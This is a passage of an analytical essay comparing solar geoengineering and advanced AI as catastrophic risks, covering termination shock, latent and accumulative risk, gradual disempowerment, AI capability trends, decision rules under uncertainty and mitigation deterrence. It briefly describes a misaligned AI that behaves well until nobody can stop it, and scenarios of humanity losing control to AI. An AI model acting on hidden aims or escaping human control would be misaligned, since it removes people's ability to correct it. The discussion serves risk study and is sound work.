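A global catastrophe could disable every system at once. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double catastrophe*, agree that society would have a strong incentive to keep the cooling going, but in their scenario a pandemic, a nuclear war or another disaster destroys its ability to do so. The particles fall out of the atmosphere over the next few years, and rapid warming strikes people who are already struggling to survive. Baum and his colleagues find the outcome difficult to predict, but consider human extinction a plausible worst case.

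Parker and Irvine accept that this could happen, but reply that modern societies depend on other complex systems, such as farming and health care, whose failure would also make a catastrophe worse. This is true, but geoengineering would add another danger, and it would arrive just when survivors were trying to grow food again.

After a nuclear war, the cold from the smoke would eventually give way to the warming that the injections had masked, and Tang and Kemp doubt that anyone would restart the injections in time. The blasts and their electromagnetic pulses could wreck aircraft, airfields and air traffic control. Governments would be looking for food and shelter, and countries that had just fought each other would have trouble agreeing on a global temperature. It would also be hard to persuade freezing survivors to restart the injections, even if they needed the cooling a few years later.

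A severe solar storm would kill far fewer people directly, but it would leave almost no time to prepare. Its material can reach the Earth in less than a day, and some of its radiation takes only eight minutes. Tang and Kemp expect electrical failures lasting months, possibly years, and satellite navigation could be out for months. Radiation would limit how long crews could fly, especially at the high altitudes needed for injection. Spare aircraft would be little help if they relied on the same satellites and power grid.

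Estimates of the chance of such a storm in a decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%. If those rates held for a century, the chance over that century would be between about 4.5% and 90%. This range is too wide to conclude much except that planners should take the possibility seriously.

### From the risk of war to the risk of a shock

A small yearly risk adds up over a long programme. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

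- For p = 0.1%, it is about 10%.
- For p = 1%, it is about 63%.

Estimates of p are few and uncertain. One model that Tang and Kemp cite puts the yearly chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9%, near the top of this range.

These are the chances of war. A war would cause a termination shock only if the programme was masking more than a few tenths of a degree of warming at the time, the war stopped injections everywhere, and nobody restarted them for many months.

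Suppose that the programme masks enough warming for 50 of the 100 years, that half of all nuclear wars would stop every system, and that in half of those cases nobody would restart in time. With a 1% yearly risk of war, the yearly risk of a shock during those 50 years is

1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%,

which adds up to about 12%. With a 0.1% yearly risk of war, it adds up to about 1.2%. The two halves are invented, but they show where people disagree. Parker and Irvine would put the chance of a failed restart far below half for most disruptions, while Tang and Kemp would probably put it above half after a nuclear war. For a war that shattered every capable country, the two pairs largely agree.

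The steps are also linked, because a world of hostile powers is more likely to have a nuclear war, less likely to have cut its emissions, and worse at agreeing on how to restart the cooling. Estimating the chance of each step as if the world were peaceful and cooperative would therefore understate the overall risk.

### Latent risk

A latent risk is a danger that becomes active only when something else goes wrong. Tang and Kemp argue that geoengineering would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse. A dam can do the same for a town that used to flood every spring. It prevents floods for decades, so people build on the flood plain, and an earthquake that would once have caused minor damage can now break the dam and drown them.

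Estrada and colleagues tried to put numbers on this. Most earlier economic assessments had left termination shock out, so the cooling looked better than it should have. Their model includes ordinary damage, which rises with temperature, and a chance of catastrophic damage, which depends on how fast the planet warms:

chance of catastrophe = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(r − 8))).

Here r is the fastest rate of warming so far, as a multiple of a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year. The chance of a catastrophe is about 2% when r is 6 and 50% when r is 8. A catastrophe at 3°C of warming costs a quarter of the world's output.

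In one scenario, a programme began in 2020 and kept temperatures on a moderate path while emissions stayed very high. If it never failed, it reduced the present value of this century's total damage by about 55% compared with no programme. If it stopped in 2030, when it was masking about 0.4°C of warming, and that warming returned over eight years, the damage was 15% higher than with no programme. If it stopped in 2050, when it was masking about 1°C, the damage was more than four times as high, even though the warming took 15 years to return.

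Estrada and colleagues rightly describe their figures as illustrative, and the direction of their result is more credible than its size. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so the threshold of eight times the safe rate and the loss of a quarter of output are informed guesses. They also chose very high emissions so that catastrophe would be possible with or without the programme, not because they expected emissions to be that high.

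In their model, if nobody cuts emissions, the expected damage is greatest when a programme has about a 3% chance of failing each year. A less reliable programme does less harm because it would probably fail early, before the world had come to depend on it to offset much warming.

Advanced AI could also pose a latent risk, since a system with the wrong aims might behave well until nobody could stop it. Switching it off early would remove that danger, whereas the danger from a large geoengineering programme comes from switching it off. If hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on AI, a sudden AI shutdown would also do harm.

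*The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of geoengineering and asset prices, treats termination as a default on an "ecological debt". A programme could hold the temperature steady for decades while continued emissions increased this debt. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would reduce the debt, so less warming would return if the cooling stopped.

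## In what sense these risks grow slowly

A geoengineering programme that masked warming for decades and then failed would build up danger slowly and release it fast. People who call a risk gradual may be referring to only the build-up or only the release. They can mean any of three claims, which do not all have to be true at once.

People who say a risk grows slowly may mean one of three things. The first is that the capacity to cause harm grows over years. Snow can build up on a mountainside without hurting anyone, then slide and bury a village in a minute. The second is that the harm itself accumulates. No single cigarette does much damage to a smoker's lungs, but forty years of smoking can kill. The third is that the ability to turn back shrinks. Someone walking out on tidal sand may be safe for an hour, but the way back gets longer with every step as the tide comes in.

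### How a slow build-up can strike suddenly

A hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the rate for some technology is 0.01% a year and stays there. The chance of a catastrophe over 50 years is then about 0.5%. Now suppose that the rate starts at 0.01% but climbs smoothly, doubling every decade. It ends at 0.32% a year and averages about 0.09%, so the chance over 50 years is

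1 − exp(−0.0009 × 50) ≈ 4.4%.

| Years elapsed | Chance so far, constant rate | Chance so far, rate doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.43% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.4% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for AI or geoengineering. With the rising rate, half of the risk falls in the last decade. There is a 99% chance of getting through the first 30 years without a catastrophe. Someone looking back on those quiet years would see nothing alarming, even though more than three-quarters of the risk would still lie ahead. A hazard rate describes how likely an event is, not how long it lasts, so the catastrophe could still happen in a single afternoon.

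The doubling time matters as much as the starting rate. If the rate doubled every year, the chance would reach about 14% within ten years.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The argument about loss of control usually ends in what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society over time, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

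Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everybody. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot instead of cooperating because they no longer trust their governments or the news. Countries busy with their own crises fail to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

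The trigger matters less here than the state of the world when it occurs. In a healthier society, the same blackout might cause only a terrible month. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

One could accept both Toby Ord's definition of catastrophe and most of the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh quotes him as meaning a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total, which seems to exclude gradual catastrophes. But he is concerned with the moment when humanity fails for good, and a long decline could contain such a moment even if nobody noticed it at the time. Ord himself has contrasted nuclear war, which could come suddenly, with climate change, which is continuous and takes effect late.

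A more serious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble spreads, but not that recovery would be impossible, and links between countries also carry food, vaccines and loans. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor for early warning signs, but she concedes that researchers don't yet know which signs would indicate that a threshold was near. Her scenario is coherent, but she doesn't estimate its probability.

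### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario involves visible breakdowns, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future while the economy booms. Companies, governments and individuals only have to keep choosing AI because it works better or costs less, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems cannot run without people. AI could end that dependence, which would also make people's deliberate steering less effective.

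About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend, and people would lose those wages if AI did the work. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which will make the machines even more necessary. Wages might be a misleading guide to this shift. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay rises for a while as automation spreads, then collapses before machines have taken over the last tasks.

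Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, spread and select ideas, a harmful one could flourish without human followers. Ideas might also change faster than people could learn to resist the bad ones.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and reliant on automated police could ignore its citizens more safely than any oil state can.

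Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one system can weaken another, so the systems may not keep each other in check. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the problem of lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control less and less of what happens. Disempowerment could also be absolute, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford food. Only absolute disempowerment would kill people on the scale of a global catastrophe. Relative disempowerment could still count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity would have lost the power to choose its future.

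*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, asks who would own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely outcome would then be extreme power for a few people, which is also bad but is a different problem from the disempowerment of everybody. The author guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everybody is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

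Ownership has not always been enough to keep power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost ground to entrepreneurs. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that since the aristocracy's decline is not generally considered a bad thing, a peaceful decline in human power might not be either. The comparison is less comforting than he suggests, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air as they did.

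The online notes also point out that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This is a good reason to fear disempowerment less than a sudden takeover. But people usually respond through votes, strikes and taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose their force. If they are right, people would have the most power to respond at the start, when there was still little evidence that they needed to.

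Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would limit them. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so conditions are unlikely to worsen uniformly across the world.

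This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but it is not very reassuring. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance could also make a gradual change abrupt. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, the expectation of very advanced AI might set off an upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

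### Small shocks to a fragile society

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) argues that researchers have looked too hard for single, spectacular causes. It treats risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, the terms used earlier for the icy path, so doubling the vulnerability raises the risk as much as doubling the hazard. Past civilisations often declined slowly and for several reasons at once. When one was already weak, a small outside shock could destabilise it.

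They acknowledge that some hazards would be so overwhelming that a society's condition would hardly matter. A hostile superintelligence might be one of them.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for air. Others exist because people failed to act, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Some are side effects of things people build, and a few are deliberate, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. They list stratospheric aerosol injection among the side effects, along with security flaws in widely used computer chips. They write that even a temporary interruption of injection could backfire heavily, though the simulations described in the previous section suggest that a large programme would have to stop for many months for this to happen.

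AI could also make society more vulnerable to disasters that it did not cause. Society might survive unemployment, automated cyberattacks or propaganda individually, but Liu and colleagues worry that together they could damage international cooperation so badly that governments would handle climate change or engineered diseases worse. The same damage would threaten a geoengineering programme that needed several governments to restart it after a breakdown.

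### When turning back gets harder

An argument that geoengineering is an accumulative risk would have to begin with carbon dioxide, which accumulates in the atmosphere, unlike the particles. If emissions continued, the operators would have to mask a little more warming each year.

If a programme masked an extra 0.2°C of warming each decade, it would mask 0.4°C after 20 years, which Parker and Irvine estimate is about the most that operators could safely switch off at once. After 50 years it would mask 1°C, and a safe phase-out would take another 50 years. No single year's increase would look dangerous, but farmers might plant for the cooled climate, governments might put off emission cuts, and the world would become steadily less able to cope if a war or a cyberattack stopped the aircraft.

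This fits well with Kasirzadeh's pattern of a long build-up followed by a trigger. It is easier to monitor than her AI scenario because the warming that a programme masks can be estimated in degrees, while dependence on AI has no comparable unit. Governments would also know how to reduce the masked warming, by cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air.

Dependence on AI could still grow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loop in which AI sets the pace of work, so that only more AI can keep up, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. A hospital or an electricity company might keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off its AI but not dare to, because it had no other way to do the work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what matters is whether people can reverse such a handover in practice. Backup systems, rehearsals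 and staff who still know the job would help, but they cost money, and a company that never needs them will be tempted to cut them.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Railways are a simple example. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before its Civil War. It was still possible to choose between them then. Once a country has laid thousands of miles of track to one gauge, switching to another is worthwhile only if the new gauge is much better.

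For geoengineering, the two halves of the dilemma could overlap. The Royal Society has warned that detecting even a programme's effect on surface temperature might take decades, and in the example above, stopping abruptly becomes risky after two decades. The operators could therefore lose the chance to stop quickly and safely before they had clear evidence of what the programme was doing. Some people POST consulted think the problem could begin even earlier, if research spending "locks in" a path towards deployment at the expense of alternatives.

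Early decisions about training data, or about whether to publish a model's weights, may shape later AI systems. Jedlička calls these lasting effects "foundational imprints". The decisions are easiest to change while the systems are still too weak for their flaws to show.

Collingridge's dilemma is only a tendency, because models and small trials can reveal some effects early, and people can deliberately keep alternatives open. Even so, it gives a reason to be less reassured by a slow start.

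### How fast AI is moving

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long each test task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The task length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. These differences are larger than they look:

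- Doubling every 196 days is growth of about 3.6 times a year.
- Doubling every four months is growth of 8 times a year.
- Doubling every 89 days is growth of about 17 times a year.

METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, which the leading models reached in the spring of 2026, so this measure can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed. In March, METR also corrected some recent values downward by up to a fifth. Running a power station is much harder than succeeding half the time on a well-defined task, and seizing one would be harder still.

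Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress sped up in 2024 and has since been fairly steady, at about 14 points a year. Task length has doubled repeatedly, while the index has risen in a nearly straight line. Both measures can be right, since each doubling of task length might correspond to a fixed number of points. Neither measures danger, which depends on more than ability.

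Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Jack Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century.

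Some of the gap comes from differences in what the forecasters were asked. The Institute's definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute also thinks, based on recent test results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Still, 2050 is not far off. Governments signed the UN climate convention 34 years ago, in 1992, and the world's annual emissions are higher now than they were then.

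AI's abilities are therefore not growing slowly, and its capacity to do harm is probably not growing slowly either. Dependence on AI grows much more slowly, because ministries and hospitals take years to reorganise themselves around a new tool. The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario may also grow slowly until the trigger. Institutions that treat AI as a whole as a slow-growing risk may plan for the pace at which people adopt it and be unprepared for how fast its abilities improve.

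### How fast solar geoengineering is moving

Solar geoengineering has no equivalent of METR's task lengths, so the closest measure of progress is funding. POST counts $340 million from 2007 to 2025, about half of it from public sources. SRM360's *SRM Funding Tracker* covers the same years, and SRM360 considers it a conservative estimate because it includes only the payments SRM360 knows about.

The growth has been steep, and most of it is recent. The Taipei Times (2025), using an earlier edition of the tracker, reported a total of $191.7 million up to the end of 2024, of which $112.1 million came in the last five years, or about $22 million a year. In 2025, commercial and philanthropic sources alone provided more than $60 million, according to POST. The difference between the older and newer totals is not a reliable measure of a single year's funding, since the later edition may include older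 payments that the earlier one missed.

SRM360 (2026) links much of the 2025 surge in funding to venture capital for one company, the US-Israeli start-up Stardust. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, reports that Stardust had raised $75 million, including $60 million in one round, and planned airborne experiments for April 2026. The Arctic Stabilization Initiative wants to cool the Arctic by a different method, thinning clouds that trap heat. SRM360 reports that the initiative has raised $9 million, is seeking $60 million in all, and hopes to run field experiments within a few years.

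Those dates are for experiments, which are tiny compared with deployment. POST describes small outdoor trials as releasing between a kilogram and a ton of material, and intermediate ones up to 1,000 tonnes. Cooling the planet by one degree would take over 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, at least 5,000 times as much as the largest of these trials. The field is also still very small. Investment in the energy transition, including clean energy, passed $2 trillion in 2024, about 10,000 times what solar geoengineering had received in total by then.

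However, research spending may be a poor predictor of when deployment will start. By the earlier estimate, one degree of cooling would cost at least $16 billion a year, nearly fifty times the total spent on research since 2007. A large government could fund that in one budget, but designing and building a new fleet of aircraft would take years, and other governments would probably notice.

Geoengineering's physical capacity grows more slowly than AI's. The warming it masks also grows slowly, and would take decades to reach a dangerous level unless a programme began by cooling the planet a great deal. But termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a programme stopped suddenly, would not be slow, and a government might decide to start geoengineering within weeks of a failed harvest.

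## Choosing between a risky technology and going without it

People want superintelligence and solar geoengineering for their benefits, and each might make other catastrophes less likely. Going without either technology therefore carries risks too, since geoengineering could hold off dangerous warming and a well-aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and pandemics. By contrast, a government that could prevent an asteroid impact would only have to consider the cost of the defence, because nobody gains from an impact.

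Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes using a risky technology as a gamble that would greatly improve human life if it worked and could end civilization if it failed. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone broke and chronically ill might play, because the gamble looks more attractive the worse life is without it.

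### Two earlier gambles

Before American physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, some of them worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, but their 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". Countries have since set off more than 2,000 other bombs, and physicists now understand very well why the air did not burn.

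In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. They did not know, and nobody knows now, whether any aliens who received it would help, harm or ignore humanity. A reply would take about 50,000 years. Other groups have since sent messages to nearer stars.

The lack of any disaster so far does not show that either decision was wise. Research could help more with the bomb than with the aliens, because better physics could settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, while no calculation can predict how unknown aliens would behave. The chemistry of geoengineering is more like the bomb problem. A superintelligence with unknown aims is closer to the aliens, although researchers can at least study its weaker predecessors.

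### Three rules for the AI decision

Baum asks whether people should launch a general AI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. His numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

An option's expected value is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If survival is worth the same with or without AI, only the chance of survival matters. That chance is 50% with the launch and 40% without it, so launching has the higher expected value.

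That answer assumes that a successful AI would remove all the other threats. Suppose it only cut them from 60% to 30%. The chance of survival after a launch would then be

0.5 × 0.7 = 35%,

and going without would be better. To make the launch worthwhile, a successful AI would have to bring the other threats below 20%.

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the better worst case, regardless of probabilities. Extinction is the worst case with or without AI, so maximin favors neither option. If humanity were safe without AI, maximin would recommend never launching it, however small the risk. By the same reasoning, the Manhattan Project physicists should have cancelled the Trinity test, since no war could be worse than a burning atmosphere.

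A strict safety threshold forbids any technology whose chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds some limit, such as 1%. It forbids this launch, even though going without AI is more dangerous in the example. If the limit applied to both options, neither would pass. The threshold gives an answer only because it treats doing nothing as the default, which is reasonable when doing nothing is fairly safe.

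Maximising expected value has the opposite weakness. Baum also imagines an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone and a 51% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. If humanity would otherwise be safe, launching the AI raises the expected population by 2%, so someone maximising expected population would risk everyone alive for that gain. If success would multiply the population by a thousand, they would accept a 99.8% chance of extinction. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the rule, or at least to doubt that a larger population makes up for killing the present one.

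### What waiting changes

Instead of launching a risky technology now or giving it up for good, people could wait while research continues, which Baum recommends for geoengineering. For AI, he thinks it is already worth working out which systems would be safe to launch.

Suppose that the 60% risk without AI is spread evenly over a century. Each decade then carries a risk of about 8.8%, so humanity has a 91.2% chance of getting through a ten-year wait. If research in that time cuts the risk from AI to 30%, the chance of survival is

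0.912 × 0.7 ≈ 64%.

| Choice | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 50% |
| Never launch | 40% |
| Wait ten years, cut AI's risk to 30%, then launch | 64% |
| Wait ten years, make no progress, then launch | 46% |

Waiting loses four percentage points if the research fails and gains fourteen if it succeeds, so it is the best choice as long as the research has at least a one-in-four chance of success. The options still tie under maximin, because extinction remains possible in every row. A launch would still exceed the risk threshold, but research could eventually bring the risk below it.

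The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes nobody else launches during the ten years. If a less careful developer would launch in that time, the delay could make things worse.

People can also make going without AI less dangerous. If they cut the 60% chance of catastrophe without AI to 40%, never launching would give a 60% chance of survival, which is better than launching now. Baum therefore suggests that cutting greenhouse gas emissions and helping the world's poor could reduce the risk from AI, by making humanity less likely to become desperate enough to justify launching it. He adds that this depends on how AI develops, since a company that builds it for profit may not care how desperate the world is.

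Going without general AI might also require people to give up some of their computing technology. Baum points out that general AI could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, whereas nuclear weapons need exotic materials. Banning geoengineering would require giving up much less, since aircraft that spread sulphur at 20 kilometres have few other uses.

### The same rules applied to geoengineering

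For geoengineering, the choice is between severe warming without it and a possible termination shock with it. The Royal Society gives a greater than one-third chance that warming will exceed 3°C by 2100. In some scenarios, much of the world's land would at times be too hot and humid for people to cool themselves by sweating, and anyone without air conditioning or other shelter could die.

An expected-value calculation can favour geoengineering even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. In *The Geoengineering Put*, the economic model described earlier, a programme has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or 22% over 50 years, and nobody ever restarts it. Termination permanently lowers productivity, by 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million, and the returning heat does further damage. Under the main assumptions, people are still better off with geoengineering, partly because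 it can prevent decades of damage before much masked warming builds up. They can be better off without it if termination is very likely and does substantial harm at moderate carbon dioxide levels.

A loss of 12.5% would be terrible, but civilization would survive it. Baum worries about collapse. He thinks it quite plausible that civilization could endure the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse if the same warming arrived abruptly. If so, he argues, it may be best to do without geoengineering, however painful the warming and however unlikely the shock. This reasoning is close to maximin, but it only works if civilization could survive ordinary warming. If both paths could end in collapse, maximin again favors neither.

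Whether a solar geoengineering programme met a safety threshold would depend on what counted as failure. If any termination counted, a programme with a 22% chance of termination would exceed a 1% limit. The same programme would pass if only a global catastrophe counted and one termination in a hundred led to one, because the risk would then be about 0.2%. A small programme would pass more easily than a large one because operators could safely switch it off.

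While governments wait to decide on solar geoengineering, carbon dioxide accumulates, so a later programme would have to mask more warming to reach the same temperature. Preparation also takes time. Parson and Keith estimate that 0.1°C of cooling might be possible within a decade, but that 1°C would require one to two decades of aircraft development. A government that started preparing only after a disaster could not cool the planet much for years.

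*The Geoengineering Put* compares rules for when to start geoengineering and finds that immediate deployment that prevents all further warming gives the best result. But its model uses a fixed yearly chance of termination, so waiting cannot reveal whether the true chance is higher. In reality, that is one of the main things people would want to learn before deployment. This strengthens Baum's case for doing research before making a decision, provided that governments cut emissions in the meantime. Emissions cuts reduce both the warming the world would suffer without geoengineering and the warming that would return if a programme stopped.

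### Worse than what?

Whether geoengineering would be worse than warming depends on which future people compare it with. In a world that would otherwise warm by 3°C, a programme that masks 1°C of warming probably prevents a great deal of harm. Compared with a world that reached the same 2°C by cutting emissions, it adds side effects, more acidic oceans and the danger of rapid warming if the programme stopped suddenly, with no extra cooling. A supporter and an opponent who make different comparisons could therefore agree about every effect of the programme and still reach opposite conclusions.

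In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp decline to say which risk is greater, partly because of this problem. The answer also depends on how sensitive the climate is and how well governments would cooperate, and different people would gain and lose in the two worlds. Baum's AI example has a similar problem, because the 60% depends on what people would do about war and climate change if they were not expecting AI to help.

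The comparison gets harder still if the prospect of using a technology changes how bad it would be to go without it. Someone who compares geoengineering with 3°C of warming assumes that emissions would be the same either way. If the prospect of cooling makes governments cut emissions less, a programme could return a 3°C world to 2°C and still leave people worse off than if nobody had ever proposed it.

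### Mitigation deterrence

Mitigation deterrence is the worry that the prospect of a remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. People also call it moral hazard, an insurance term for taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* objects to that term, arguing that the problem is simply one remedy crowding out another, but calls the effect "clearly real".

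It can be sensible to take some extra risk when a technology offers protection. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, gives the example of seat belts, which may lead people to drive faster. Arriving sooner has advantages, so a driver may reasonably trade some of the added safety for speed. In economic models, slower emission cuts likewise tend to be best when geoengineering is available. In *The Geoengineering Put*, the prospect of geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4% and raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%.

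Slower emission cuts do harm when people overestimate how well solar geoengineering would work, or when the people who save money by delaying are not the ones who will bear the risk. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt usually shares the risk of a crash, but people who put off emission cuts today might be dead before their grandchildren have to keep flying the aircraft that maintain the cooling.

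Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested this worry in a laboratory game with 104 people. Each group of four players held 200 tokens in total, worth real money, and faced a disaster that would destroy the tokens they kept. Each token a player gave up protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so giving up 100 protected all the rest. In some sessions, if a group gave up fewer than 100 tokens, any single player could launch a free but risky technology for the whole group. If it worked, everyone kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them all.

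Standard theory, which assumes that players care only about their average winnings, predicted that the technology would reduce contributions or leave them unchanged. Mostly it raised them:

| Chance that the technology works | Average tokens contributed | Groups that reached 100 | Players who chose to launch, if their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |
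| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |

Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more because they feared somebody else would launch. That fear was reasonable, because if each of four players has a 15% chance of launching and they decide independently, the chance that at least one launches is about 48%.

Contributions fell only when the technology was 90% likely to work, and that drop was not statistically significant for the groups as a whole. A later experiment, reported in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy 2026), gives more reason for concern. Geoengineering again generally increased cooperation, but much less so as it became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to contribute less, while those it could hurt contributed more. Successful research might therefore make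 deterrence worse, a disadvantage of waiting that the earlier calculation left out.

Surveys have mostly found that learning about solar geoengineering has little effect on support for cutting emissions. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,500 Americans, some of whom read a short, balanced account of stratospheric injection. The account did not significantly change their average support for policies to cut emissions, and it made them less confident that technology could solve global warming without such cuts. In earlier work that the paper cites, a very optimistic description did reduce support. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* measured behavior as well as stated opinions, by counting donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions among 2,284 Americans. Information about geoengineering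 made no significant difference in that study either.

People seem to expect geoengineering to weaken others' efforts to cut emissions more than it weakens their own. Parson and Keith describe an experiment in which people playing policymakers turned down clearly beneficial geoengineering because they thought others would then cut emissions less, which the others did not do. The worry is also common outside experiments. In a survey of 30 countries, people in the global South were more favourable to geoengineering than people in the North, but also more concerned that it would undermine emission cuts.

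None of these experiments tests how governments behave under pressure from industry. Olaf Corry, replying to the 2025 paper on a mailing list, doubted that public opinion decides whether geoengineering deters emission cuts. Parson and Keith made a similar point in 2024, writing that fossil fuel interests had so far been silent on geoengineering but could promote it once emission cuts seriously threatened them.

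An early example of the argument they feared has now appeared, though it did not come from an oil company. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reports that George David Banks, a former energy adviser to President Trump, urged Republicans to support research into solar geoengineering as an "insurance policy" that would temporarily allow continued fossil fuel use. One speech does not show that any government has weakened its climate policy, but such speeches are worth watching for and are more relevant evidence than another survey of people who have just heard of geoengineering.

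### Whether AI has a counterpart

The nearest counterpart in AI is the expectation that AI will solve its own safety problems. A company that expects future systems to do its alignment research has less reason to do that work now, or to slow down until somebody has done it. As with geoengineering, this could be sensible if the remedy works. The experiments with AI agents described earlier suggest that it might work for failures that researchers can measure. Companies could easily overestimate how well it works if nobody can measure the most important failures.

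A government could in principle develop solar geoengineering without adding to global warming, because sulphur particles do not emit carbon dioxide. AI that is good enough to do original alignment research, however, would probably also be good at making AI more capable. Developing it could therefore bring closer the danger it is meant to prevent, and the company developing it would have to trust the system's safety work before knowing whether the system was safe.

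AI could also discourage work on other risks. Baum describes the hope that a friendly superintelligence would end poverty and pollution and remove threats such as nuclear war. A government that counted on this might put less effort into arms control or emission cuts. That would raise the 60% in his example and make launching the AI look like the better choice, even if the AI were no safer.

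## How to study a risk that has no track record

The calculations in the previous section used invented probabilities, such as a 60% chance that humanity dies out without AI. Researchers can replace such numbers with measured frequencies for some natural hazards, but not for superintelligence or large-scale solar geoengineering. To study these two risks, they combine other evidence, such as climate models and opinion surveys.

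### Counting craters and eruptions

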